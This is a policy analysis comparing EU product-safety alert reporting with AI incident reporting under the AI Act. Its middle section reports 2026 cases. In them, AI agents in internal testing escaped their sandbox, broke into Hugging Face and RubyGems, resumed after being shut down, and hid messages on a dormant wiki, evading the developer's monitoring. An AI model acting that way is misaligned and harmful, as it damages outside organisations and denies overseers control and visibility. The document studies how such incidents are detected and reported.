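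Some authorities hesitate to report dangerous products they have found. In Germany, a mistaken alert can make the state liable for damages. In Poland, a trader may dispute the test results and then appeal, and the authority notifies Safety Gate only after the final decision. The Polish authority told the researchers it would like to send alerts earlier, but would need protection from claims if an alert was wrong. Czech officials said they had to be absolutely certain of a violation before they entered a product.

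These procedures take time. Of the 37 authorities that gave an average time between detecting a product and reporting it, 20 said more than two weeks and only 11 said a week or less. One Greek case took a year and a half. Such delays can be within the rules, but until the report is made, other countries get no alert, just as if the product were never reported.

Companies have reasons not to report dangerous products, because reporting brings immediate recall costs and lost sales. If a company says nothing, inspectors may never find the product, and injuries will be scattered among hospitals that do not know of one another's cases. Alleweldt and colleagues concluded that the old directive did not deter companies enough, because new unsafe products kept arriving on the market. A growing share of goods also comes directly from sellers outside Europe, and often nobody in the EU is responsible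 for them in practice. The duty to report then falls on a company that European authorities can hardly reach.

People who are injured by dangerous products rarely report them. Rupert Kisser, who coordinated the European Injury Database, told the researchers that injured people mostly blame themselves, because carelessness, hurry or tiredness almost always plays some part. Someone who falls off a badly designed ladder is likely to think they should have been more careful, and may not think to report the ladder.

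### Attempts to measure the gap

Hospital records could in principle show how many dangerous products the alerts miss. Kisser's database collects records from the emergency departments of selected hospitals, and 15 of the 28 countries then in the EU contributed to it in 2016. Alleweldt and colleagues used it to estimate that about 11 million people a year go to an emergency department in the EU after an accident involving a product, not counting traffic accidents and injuries at work.

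The estimate hardly matches the alerts. The largest group, with 43% of the injuries, is buildings and their parts, mostly stairs and floors. The database records that a product was involved but not whether it was defective, so a trip on a sound staircase looks the same as a fall through a rotten step. The data have also become harder to use. The Commission announced that it would stop hosting the database for lack of resources, and since 2020 outside researchers have had to request analyses instead of getting the detailed records.

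Alleweldt and colleagues calculated that these injuries, together with early deaths, cost €76.6 billion a year. The total includes medical care, lost work, and lost quality of life for people who went to hospital. They assumed that 15% of it was preventable, which gives the €11.5 billion often quoted as the harm from unsafe products. The 15% comes from earlier research and interviews with experts, who considered it cautious. Assuming 10% would give €7.7 billion, and 20% would give €15.3 billion.

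The €11.5 billion includes accidents that clearer instructions or an extra safety device would have prevented, even if the product was legal and no authority would have issued an alert, so it is also not an estimate of underreporting. It can't be compared directly with the €122 million in staff costs either, because that figure covers only part of the product range. Still, the harm is large enough to justify much more testing than €415,000 can pay for.

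A more direct measure is to compare what authorities find with what they report. Germany counted 12,715 dangerous products in 2018 alone but sent only 3,223 alerts from 2005 to 2019. The law allowed much of this gap, because alerts were mandatory only for serious risks that could reach other countries. One Czech authority said it passes a product on only if it is on sale elsewhere in the EU. The German count may also include faults too small for an alert. Even so, the public database leaves out most of what inspectors find.

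Authorities can also buy products anonymously and test them, which is called mystery shopping. This works well for checking online sales because the seller can't prepare for it. But some authorities lack clear legal power to do it, and in some countries inspectors aren't allowed to hide who they are. Other authorities have no budget for purchases, or no credit card.

The Commission's joint campaigns often found that 20% or more of the products tested broke the rules, but the authorities had chosen products they already suspected. The share among all products could be far lower, so existing tests are not a substitute for a random sample.

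The Brussels Times reports that the 2026 product safety sweep checked nearly 1,700 online offers of childcare and gym products and found that 42% lacked required details, such as a responsible person in the EU. Because the sweep started from a known number of listings, authorities could repeat it on comparable listings and compare the percentages, which is more informative than comparing annual totals of alerts. But the sweep checked only the information in the listings, not whether the products were safe.

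The number of fines for late reporting could give a minimum for how often companies knew about a danger and did not report it in time. There appears to be no EU-wide count of these fines, and such a count would miss the companies that were never caught.

### Schemes that rely on many reporters

When a scheme collects reports from many bodies, a few of them will probably supply most of the reports. This can distort which products appear most dangerous, as well as the total number of reports. If cosmetics made up the same share of Italy's alerts in 2025 as in 2024, then toys, not cosmetics, were the most common product in the other countries' combined alerts. Schemes should therefore break down their annual figures by reporter, so that readers can check whether a trend disappears when they leave out the most active one.

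Each reporter should also state how much it checked. Greece sent no alerts in 2025, which is reassuring if its authority ran 10,000 laboratory tests but a reason to call the authority if it ran none. This matters for AI because Article 73 of the AI Act sends most reports to the same kind of national authority, and some of these may have as little money for testing as Cyprus had for testing toys.

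Paying for tests centrally would help too. When Cyprus tests a toy, it pays the whole cost, but the result also protects children in 29 other countries, so every country has some reason to let others do the testing. The joint tests that the Commission funds reduce this problem, and part of that money could go to testing products chosen at random. Even a few hundred random tests a year, repeated with the same method, would be better evidence of whether products are becoming safer than the total number of alerts.

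The Polish authority's request for legal protection is harder to judge. Other countries would get alerts sooner, but some alerts would be wrong and would harm innocent traders. Authorities could exchange provisional warnings on Safety Gate's internal network while a trader's appeal is pending, and the state could compensate traders who lose sales because of a mistake. That would cost public money, but without it, officials who wait for certainty take no personal risk and leave all the risk to people who buy the product in the meantime.

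## Who reports AI incidents, and what goes unreported

Authorities probably find most of the products in Safety Gate themselves. An inspector who suspects a perfume, for example, can buy a bottle and read the label without the manufacturer's help. Authorities have some similar powers over AI. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), market surveillance authorities can request documents about AI systems already on the market and evaluate the systems, and the AI Office can test general-purpose models. But testing can't establish what a model did in a particular incident, though it does show what the model is capable of. Often only the provider has a full record of the incident, so the rules rely mainly on the provider to notice it, decide that it must be reported, and report it.

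Several incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, tried out this arrangement in 2026.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

In each incident, during a company's internal testing or training, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) reached the internet and used or broke into other organisations' systems without the company intending it.

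| Incident | When it happened | Who brought it to light | When it became public | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | May and June | Outside researchers | 11 September | None as of 18 September |
| German wiki | Spring | Outside researchers | Around the start of September | Accounts conflict |
| Hugging Face | July | The victim | 16 July | Yes |
| Three organisations that an Anthropic model accessed | By late July | Anthropic | Late July | Unclear |

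Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it couldn't say whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had done it. OpenAI was supposed to raise the alarm, but it became aware of the break-in only after Hugging Face's announcement, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm's account of both companies' statements. OpenAI also informed the AI Office, as Bastians and Herbosch note.

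OpenAI had an earlier warning. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by Küsters, summarises a talk that two OpenAI employees gave in August. Staff had found and shut down an earlier stage of the agents' unauthorised activity, but the agents resumed it within two days and later reached Hugging Face. The company's monitoring had missed the activity, which was discovered after about two months because of an unrelated outage. A duty to report near misses would have covered that first discovery, so the AI Office could have known of the problem before the break-in.

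Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own records, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*. It then disclosed that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations, and on 9 September it disclosed a fourth case. Incidents like these can evidently go unnoticed in a company's records until someone has a reason to look.

Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had spent two months passing messages to one another on a dormant German-language wiki. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, but its leadership had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which cites Reuters. It also reports that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*,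 published on 18 September, states that OpenAI did not report the case. Both articles refer to a Commission warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so they may well describe the same exchange. The Next Web's account seems more likely, because it quotes Regnier as speaking of "the incident report". Outsiders cannot check which account is right, because the Commission publishes no list of the reports it receives.

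RubyGems, which distributes software written in the Ruby programming language, noticed a flood of uploads in May and closed new registrations for four days. Security companies gave the episode a name but could not explain its purpose. Four months later, three researchers, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, published evidence that the uploads came from OpenAI's agents. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* that the researchers acknowledged their evidence was circumstantial. For example, hundreds of the uploads had "oai" in their names. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used the service. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had sent no formal report.

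### The AI Office's requests for information

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The RubyGems case was not yet public, so it can't have prompted the requests.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, would not name the recipients at first. In October she confirmed that they included OpenAI,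 Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both American companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient. By late November the Commission had asked them for more. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. Four months after OpenAI's first disclosure, the regulator was still asking for the number of incidents, which a working reporting scheme would already have given it.

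A company that ignores a formal request receives a second one and can then be fined. But officials have to know what to ask about, and in these cases they mostly learned that from announcements and outside research. In early December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

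### Whether the AI Act required these reports

The duty to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models already applied when these incidents happened. It took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing, and about whether anything happened that was serious enough to report.

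Küsters argues that the Hugging Face case probably falls outside the reporting rules. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The evaluation was internal, and OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible. The reporting duty in Article 55 also applies to providers of models that are on the market. If Küsters is right, OpenAI's report to the AI Office was voluntary.

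But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, as MLex (2026) points out. An agent inside another company's systems is certainly in the real world, though OpenAI could answer that it had planned a sealed test and that the agent escaped by accident. The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks lawmakers should update the Act if the exemption does cover escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an agent leaves a controlled environment. He is probably right about what the law should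 achieve, but the meaning of its wording is still open to dispute.

A narrower argument may be stronger, because only one of the two models involved in the break-in was an unreleased research model. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already placed that model on the EU market, the company was a provider under Article 55, and an exemption for unreleased models would not obviously cover what GPT-5.6 Sol did, even with its safeguards switched off for the test. This would fit Bastians and Herbosch's conclusion that OpenAI had to report this incident but that the duty may not cover future ones. An incident involving only unreleased models would be much harder to bring under the Act.

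HSF Kramer notes that an incident's seriousness depends on its consequences. In the Hugging Face case, the agents gained access to internal datasets and credentials, which fits the code of practice's category of a serious cybersecurity breach fairly well. In the wiki case, the site was dormant, nothing was stolen, and nobody has shown measurable harm, so The Next Web finds no deadline that clearly applies. The seriousness of the RubyGems case is disputed. The researchers concluded that the agents had tried to steal users' access keys. OpenAI told Reuters (*OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, 2026) that the agents had carried out "benign tasks" and retrieved public information, and later added that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI is right, the incident was mostly a nuisance. Only OpenAI can fully check this,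 and it also has to decide whether the incident was reportable.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. OpenAI has said it is still investigating and is in touch with RubyGems. It called the wiki case an instance of misalignment (a model acting in ways its developer did not intend) and said the industry should already have agreed on reporting standards. On 16 September it disclosed more cases and announced an internal framework for faster reporting. OpenAI's and Anthropic's formal replies to the Commission do not appear to be public.

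Product law also applies only to products on the market. An AI model can harm people outside the company while it is still being tested, which a prototype hair dryer is unlikely to do. Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting laws should cover models that companies use only internally. These models will often be more capable than the public ones and run with fewer safeguards. The Commission could at least state in guidance whether a provider must report a model's escape from a test, as Küsters proposes. If the question is instead settled case by case, each company will be left to interpret the law in its own favour.

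### What other people can see

Even a provider that wants to report everything will miss some incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan et al., 2025) found that people, not automated monitors, raised 38.3% of the incidents studied at a large provider. These were operational failures, such as a service that stopped responding or returned bad output, so the figure can't be applied directly to harms. Harms should be harder for software to detect, because a model that gives bad medical advice produces a fluent answer rather than an error message. A scheme that accepted only incidents detected by the provider's monitors would lose many of the reports that now come from people.

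Victims of an AI agent often can't tell where the damage came from. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events over five days and suspected a leading AI developer, but could not identify the model, according to Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap*. RubyGems said it couldn't tell who had written the uploads. Victims may also have to report to authorities other than the AI Office. If an attack exposes personal data, European law gives the organisation that held the data 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. Operators of essential services may have to send a cybersecurity authority an early warning within 24 hours. Neither report has to go to the AI Office. Because victims may not be able to name the model, several authorities could hold reports about the same one without realising it, unless they share what they have received.

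Users see only their own conversations, so someone who gets dangerous advice can't tell how many other people got it. They may blame the way they worded the question, much as people blame themselves for falling off a badly designed ladder. A rejected job applicant may not know that an AI system was involved in the decision. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool, but complaints will come mainly from people who noticed a problem and thought an AI model caused it.

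Deployers are better placed because they see many cases. A hospital that uses an AI system to sort referrals could notice that the system keeps ranking one group of patients too low. But the hospital can't tell whether other hospitals have the same problem, or whether the fault lies in the system, the underlying model or the hospital's own settings. From December 2027, deployers of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III will have to report serious incidents first to the provider and then to the authority. The AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build products on other companies' models. The maker of the alarm pendant could use it to report the fault in the language model.

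Independent researchers found two of the four cases in the table without access to OpenAI's systems, because the agents had left traces on public websites. They would have found nothing if the agents had done the same things on a private network, and they could not prove who was responsible until OpenAI confirmed it. The AI Act gives a formal role to one group of outside experts, the Commission's scientific panel. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre, in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

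A company's own staff can see nearly every incident, including those that leave no trace outside the company, but they also have the most to lose by reporting them.

#### Public incident databases

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors rely heavily on news articles. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find incidents in the news. These databases don't depend on a provider's willingness to report, and anyone can search them. But they mainly contain incidents that journalists noticed and thought worth covering. They will include an AI agent's hack of a famous company within days, but may never include a benefits system that wrongly turns down a few hundred people in a small town.

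Totals from these databases therefore have the same weakness as Safety Gate's yearly count of alerts, since they can rise just because more reporters are covering AI. The databases also lag behind events. An editor relying on news articles could not have linked RubyGems to OpenAI until September, four months after the first uploads.

Comparing providers' reports with incidents found by outsiders could help to measure underreporting. Suppose that in one year providers report 20 serious incidents to the AI Office, while journalists and researchers independently find 10, of which providers also reported 4, or 40%. If providers reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 50 in total, and 30 went unreported. Epidemiologists use this method to estimate how many cases of a disease doctors have missed. It assumes that the two groups find incidents independently, which is doubtful.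 A company is more likely to report something that is already in the newspapers, so the true share would be lower than 40%. The numbers for 2026 are too small to use, but the AI Office could start keeping the two lists now.

### How to get more reports

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that existing proposals conflict in design and aims, and that nobody had comprehensively analysed when each design was appropriate. Experience with products provides evidence for some of the remedies but almost none for others.

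#### Authorities that look for themselves

The evidence best supports checks by authorities, because probably very few of the alerts about the banned fragrance depended on a manufacturer coming forward. These checks need money, as the small budgets for product testing showed. The AI Office's enforcement unit had 36 people when its powers began, according to The Next Web. An open letter that Uuk describes asks the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about their models, including their safety test results.

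But testing the models on sale would not have uncovered the RubyGems incident, which happened during OpenAI's internal work. Officials would have had to inspect the company's records, and a random sample would not be enough. Suppose each of the three incidents that Anthropic first disclosed appeared in just one of 141,000 records. An official who drew 3,000 records at random would have had only about a 6% chance of finding any of them. It would be better to require every large developer to search all its records, as Anthropic did. Officials could then check the quality of the search by hiding invented incidents among the records and counting how many the company found. No regulator appears to have tried this with AI, so its value is conjecture, but it builds on a search that found real incidents.

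#### Penalties

Alleweldt and colleagues found that the old product safety rules deterred companies too little. This is evidence that weak enforcement fails, but not that large fines work. For general-purpose models, the AI Act sets the same maximum fine as for high-risk systems, 3% of turnover for a large company, and the Commission can also fine a company for supplying incomplete information.

Even a large fine has little effect if nobody is likely to discover the incident. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If the company has a 1 in 20 chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most €30 million, and it may fear that a report would cost it more than that in lost customers. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when the incidents came out, so bad news was especially unwelcome. Raising the chance of discovery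 to 1 in 4 would raise the expected fine to as much as €150 million without any change in the law. Money for outside researchers and inspections may therefore increase reporting more than a higher maximum fine would.

Penalties can also discourage a company from searching its old records, since any incident it finds may already be past the reporting deadline. Competition authorities face a similar problem with cartels, and they waive the fine for the first member that confesses. The AI Office could reduce fines for companies that find an old incident themselves and report it within days. Whether this would work for AI is unknown.

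#### Assurances and confidentiality

The Commission already states on its form that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Experience with product alerts suggests that the worry behind this statement is real, because fear of legal claims delays alerts even from public authorities. But the Polish authority wanted protection from claims, which the statement does not provide. A provider that reports an incident may still face an investigation or a lawsuit from the people it harmed, so it still has a reason to delay.

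The authority keeps a company's report about a dangerous product confidential unless an alert follows, but no published figures show whether this makes companies more willing to report. Arnold and Llerena recommend clear confidentiality rules for AI too, and the power to share reports with officials elsewhere who can act on them. They point out that the AI Act lets the Commission and EU countries exchange confidential information with non-EU countries that have agreed to protect it.

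In the German wiki case, the Commission would not reveal when OpenAI had filed its report, so outsiders could not judge whether the company had reported "without undue delay". The AI Office could keep the technical details confidential and still publish when each report was filed, when the provider became aware of the incident and the general type of harm.

#### Separating reports from punishment

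Aviation has gone furthest in protecting people who report safety problems. NASA, the American space agency, has collected safety reports from pilots and other aviation staff since 1976. Pilots can be frank because NASA has no power over their licences. NASA removes the names from the reports, and the aviation regulator may not use them to punish anyone unless they concern an accident or a crime. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days can also usually avoid a penalty.

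Safety Gate is not a precedent for this approach, because the authority that receives a manufacturer's report can also order a recall. The AI Office also receives reports and enforces the rules. Copying aviation would mean sending some reports to another body, and removing the names would hide little because only a handful of companies build the largest models. The approach might suit individual engineers better than companies. An engineer could report a failed safeguard or a near miss to an independent body, which would publish the lesson once it had similar reports from several developers. Küsters points to another part of the aviation system, independent accident investigation, which covers test flights as well as commercial ones. A similar investigator for AI could have examined the Hugging Face incident whether or not the model was on the market.

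#### Protection for whistleblowers

The AI Office has a tool that lets staff report their employer, and since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act. No figures on Safety Gate appear to show how many dangerous products come to light through company staff, so the case for this remedy rests on reasoning, but the reasoning is good. Reuters found that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks, and whoever told them had known for at least as long.

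The protection has gaps. Most employees of the leading AI developers work in the United States, where European employment rules give them little help. California's SB 53 protects some staff who report catastrophic risks, but the RubyGems incident was far from catastrophic. EU law protects people who have reasonable grounds to believe that they are reporting a breach, but an engineer can hardly be confident of that when the Commission has not decided whether the Act covers escapes during testing. The protection should therefore extend to anyone who reports an incident in good faith, even if the company had no duty to report it.

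## Describing the product or model so that others can find it

In July 2020 an authority ordered the recall of a silicone baby teether and sent an alert about it through Safety Gate. The alert contained no product name, brand, model number or barcode, and no instructions for returning the teether. It had a clear photograph, but silicone teethers look very similar. An inspector in another country could hardly have searched for it, and a parent could not have been sure that theirs was the recalled one.

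Purves and Echikson use this alert as an example of a poor one in *Combating Unsafe Products*, which the Brussels think tank ECIPE published in 2021. Their study appears to be the most detailed check of whether alerts identify the products they are about.

### How complete the alerts were in 2020

Purves and Echikson graded 918 alerts from 33 weekly overviews, published between January and August 2020. They left out cars, because car makers run their own recall systems. They also left out 102 "notifications for information", which authorities use when the risk is small or they know too little for a full alert. Each alert could earn up to 100 points, and each item received either full marks or none.

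| Item | Points | Share of alerts that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Product name | 20 | About 80% |
| Brand | 20 | 74% |
| Model name or number | 10 | About 80% |
| At least two further details, such as size, colour or serial number | 10 | 40% |
| Clear photograph | 10 | 98% |
| Description of the danger | 10 | 100% |
| Measure taken | 10 | 94% |
| Recall information | 10 | 6% had a working link to the manufacturer |

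The average score was 72.8, though the study's summary gives it as 70. More than 98% of the alerts lacked at least one item, and only 14 were complete.

The last two figures make the alerts look worse than they were. Only 58 alerts had a working link to the manufacturer's website, so about 860 fell short on recall information alone. But many of those products were never recalled, and a link doesn't help an inspector recognise a product. The average makes the alerts look better than they were, because nearly every alert got 30 points for its photograph, danger and measure. The teether got only those 30. It is more useful to know that 26% of alerts had no brand, about a fifth had no product name, and a third scored 60 or less.

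Purves and Echikson compare two alerts for USB chargers that the same authorities published in 2020. They call the May alert well designed and the August alert poor, but don't list the differences. A January alert for a third charger had no brand, product name or barcode, so it could score at most 60, and dozens of similar chargers were for sale a few clicks away. An older alert for the Samsung Galaxy Note 7, a phone that could burn its owner, scored 90 and lacked only a link to Samsung's recall page.

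The quality of an alert depends partly on the kind of product. All 11 alerts for fireworks scored above 80 and cosmetics averaged 81, while more than half of the 41 alerts for jewellery scored 50 or less. Purves and Echikson think this is because the law regulates fireworks and cosmetics closely, whereas jewellery often comes with little packaging and few markings. Inspectors can't record a model number if none is printed, and even printed numbers can be hard to identify. The photograph of one necklace showed several numbers, but nobody could tell whether they were barcodes, batch numbers or model numbers.

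Amazon and Rakuten, which run online marketplaces, helped pay for the study, and Echikson was a consultant to Rakuten. Marketplaces have to find and remove listings that match an alert, so they benefit from a finding that the authorities write poor alerts. The scoring also favours the details a marketplace needs to search its listings, giving 40 of the 100 points to name and brand. But the study lists its individual grades and the alerts are public, so anyone can check the grades. The missing brands would be a problem under any scoring.

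The later General Product Safety Regulation deals with part of this. The old directive mentioned a product reference or batch number only as an example of what a producer might provide. The Regulation requires manufacturers to mark every product with a type, batch or serial number or something else that identifies it, and to give their name and address. If the product is too small, they can put these details on the packaging. Online offers must include a picture and the product's identifiers. The Commission may also set up a tracing system for products likely to pose a serious risk.

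Nobody appears to have repeated the grading since these rules took effect, so it is unclear how much alerts have improved. The 2026 sweep of online offers suggests that many sellers ignore the rules.

### What identifies an AI model

A hosted model can change overnight and keep its name, unlike a charger, which is given a number at the factory and is still the same charger a year later.

Suppose the alarm pendant runs on Tern 2, a language model from the developer Norrland AI (both invented). The pendant passes its safety tests and goes on sale in January 2028. On 9 February Norrland replaces the model's weights with a version trained to recognise prank calls, but keeps the name Tern 2. From that day the pendant dismisses many callers with slurred speech. The pendant company has changed nothing, so its software has the same version number. An alert that named only "Tern 2" would cover both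 the safe model and the dangerous one, and an authority that tested the pendant in January would have found nothing wrong.

An alert about a hosted model needs a version and a date. Some developers offer dated versions that stay fixed, alongside a general name that always points to the newest one. If the developer doesn't label its versions, the dates when the faulty one was running may be the only way for outsiders to identify it. Purves and Echikson praise Australian recall notices for giving the dates when a product was on sale, which help buyers work out whether they have it. The equivalent for a hosted model would be "answers from Tern 2 since 9 February".

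Weights and dates may still not be enough to identify the model, because its behaviour also depends on its system prompt (the instructions it receives before a user begins) and on the tools it can use, such as a connection to an ambulance service. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's code for providers of the most capable models, treats copies with different tools or safeguards as different versions of one model.

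The pendant company's engineer can find out which part to name in the alert by changing one part at a time. Say she plays 400 recordings of slurred speech to the system and it dismisses 100 of them. She deletes a line about drunk callers from the system prompt, and it dismisses 94. She then restores the line and switches back to the January version of the model, and it dismisses 8. The fault is mainly in the new weights, so other companies that use Tern 2 need to know about it. If deleting the line had solved the problem, an alert about the pendant would have been enough. She can run this test only if Norrland has kept the January version available.

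#### Hashes and altered weights

Anyone who has downloaded a model can identify it more exactly with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, gives a 64-character code for a file of any size, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different code. If the code for a downloaded file matches the one in an alert, the two files are virtually certain to be identical. Large models usually consist of many files. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording where digital content comes from, suggests a single top-level record that refers to all of them.

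Matching hashes fails once somebody alters the weights. If Tern 2 has 70 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each, a user might compress them to 4 bits each, shrinking the model from about 140 gigabytes to about 35, so that it runs on a cheaper machine. The compressed model would probably still dismiss many callers with slurred speech, but none of its hashes would match. Saving the same weights in a different file format changes the hash too. So although a match proves that someone has the affected model, people whose files don't match may have it too.

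This is why an alert also needs to name the parent model, the model from which a derivative was made. A company whose model descends from the February version of Tern 2 can then recognise that its model may have the same fault, whatever that model is called, but only if whoever made the derivative recorded the parent.

Providers of general-purpose models in the EU should already have most of these details. The *Model Documentation Form*, which belongs to the same code of practice, has fields for a unique name, the public versions, the release date, any parent models and evidence that the model is authentic. That evidence can be a hash for a downloadable model or the web address of the service for a hosted one. The address is much weaker evidence because it doesn't show which weights produce the answers. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose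 AI models* (2025) also includes the versioned name and the parent model, so those two are already meant to be public.

### What the reporting forms ask for

The forms for reporting incidents include little of this. The Commission has a draft form for high-risk systems, the *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), and a second form for general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), the second form dates from 4 November 2025 and follows the list of information in the code of practice. Sidhu and colleagues proposed a third form in 2026.

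| What the form asks for | Commission, high-risk systems (draft) | Commission, general-purpose models (as listed in the code) | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | System name and EU database number | "The model involved" | Model name |
| Version | Software and firmware version | Not listed separately | Model version |
| Release date | No | Not listed | Yes, optional |
| Hash of the weights | No | Not listed | No |
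| Parent model | No | Not listed | No |
| System prompt | No | Not listed, though the later analysis covers "the inputs used" | No separate field |
| Connected tools | No | Not listed | Yes, optional |
| Who was affected | Estimated number of users | The victim or affected group | Users and non-users |
| Cause | Likely cause, then root cause in the final report | Chain of events, then root cause | Suspected factors |
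| Stage of the report | Yes | Apparently not | Yes |

The draft form for high-risk systems reads as if the Commission had written it for physical products. It has fields for a serial number and a lot number, and in one place it calls the provider the "manufacturer". The "Model" field probably refers to the model of the pendant, since it is next to the catalogue number. The pendant company could therefore fill in every line correctly without mentioning Tern 2. Authorities with reports about different products built on Tern 2 would then have no way to connect them. Adding a field for the name and version of any general-purpose model inside the system would largely solve this.

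The form for general-purpose models is filled in by the developer, who knows which version was running. The code explains that "model" means the relevant version or versions, so a careful developer would name them, but one that wrote only "Tern 2" would still have filled in the field. act legal also remarks that one would expect a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

Sidhu and colleagues' form is the best of the three at describing how a model was set up. It has fields for how much the system could do on its own and which tools it could use, and reporters can repeat these fields for every system involved. They can also mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. The form has no field for a hash or a parent model, which is odd because the guidelines in the same paper recommend that companies log version identifiers, fine-tuning and changes in tool access.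 Companies that followed the guidelines would therefore have the information to report.

The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* is meant as a benchmark for all countries. The OECD started with 88 criteria, some drawn from its own portal of product recalls, and cut them to 29, of which seven are mandatory. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the framework emphasizes context: how people were using the system, how autonomous it was and whether several systems interacted. It also distinguishes causes such as misuse, human error and overreliance on the system. These details would help an analyst understand why incidents happen, but a version number is more useful to someone trying to find a particular model. The European Commission wants its reporting to align with the OECD's, though the Commission's draft form collects little of this context.

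Such differences make it hard to combine reports. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, as they stood in May 2024. Together they held more than 1,500 entries, some probably about the same events, but they shared only six fields: identification number, title, description, date, developer and deployer. Only AIAAIC had a field for the system's name. A researcher could use the shared fields to find the incidents involving a particular company, but not those involving a particular model.

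### An alert about Tern 2

An authority that heard about the pendant in March 2028 could send out the following alert. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry | Who can see it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and status | 2028/0041, first notice, 20 March 2028 | Everyone | Now |
| Model | Tern 2, from Norrland AI | Everyone | Now |
| Affected version | Version of 9 February 2028, which users of the hosted service have received since that day | Everyone | Now |
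| Downloadable copies | SHA-256 codes for all 30 files | Everyone | Now |
| Parent model | Tern 2, January version | Everyone | Now |
| Danger | The model may mistake slurred speech for drunkenness and dismiss a call for help. A person having a stroke could go without an ambulance. | Everyone | Now |
| Evidence | It dismissed 100 of 400 test calls; the January version dismissed 8 | Everyone | Now |
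| What to do | Companies that sort emergency calls: return to the January version, or have a person answer. Pendant wearers: phone 112. | Everyone | Now |
| Connected tools | The pendant's system can call an ambulance | Everyone | Now |
| System prompt | Full text | Authorities | Now |
| Test recordings | 400 audio files | Authorities | Now |
| Person who found the fault | Name and contact details | The authority that received the report | Now |
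| Norrland's customers | List of companies that use the February version | Authorities | By 3 April |
| Other affected products | Under investigation | Everyone, once confirmed | By 17 April |
| People exposed | About 4,000 pendant wearers, others unknown | Everyone | Update by 17 April |
| Cause | Under investigation | Everyone in outline, authorities in full | By 31 May |

This would do well on the 2020 scoring, and most of it would fit on one page. Norrland or the pendant company could supply everything marked "now" within a day or two.

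Developers should publish the hashes of downloadable models. Under the *Model Documentation Form*, the evidence of authenticity goes only to the AI Office and national authorities, and only when they request it, so companies that build on a model don't receive it. Those companies need the hashes to check their copies, and secrecy protects nothing because anyone who has the files can calculate them. If a model is only hosted, nobody outside the developer can calculate a hash, and publishing one would not help users. The developer should still record it so that an authority can later check which weights were running on a given day.

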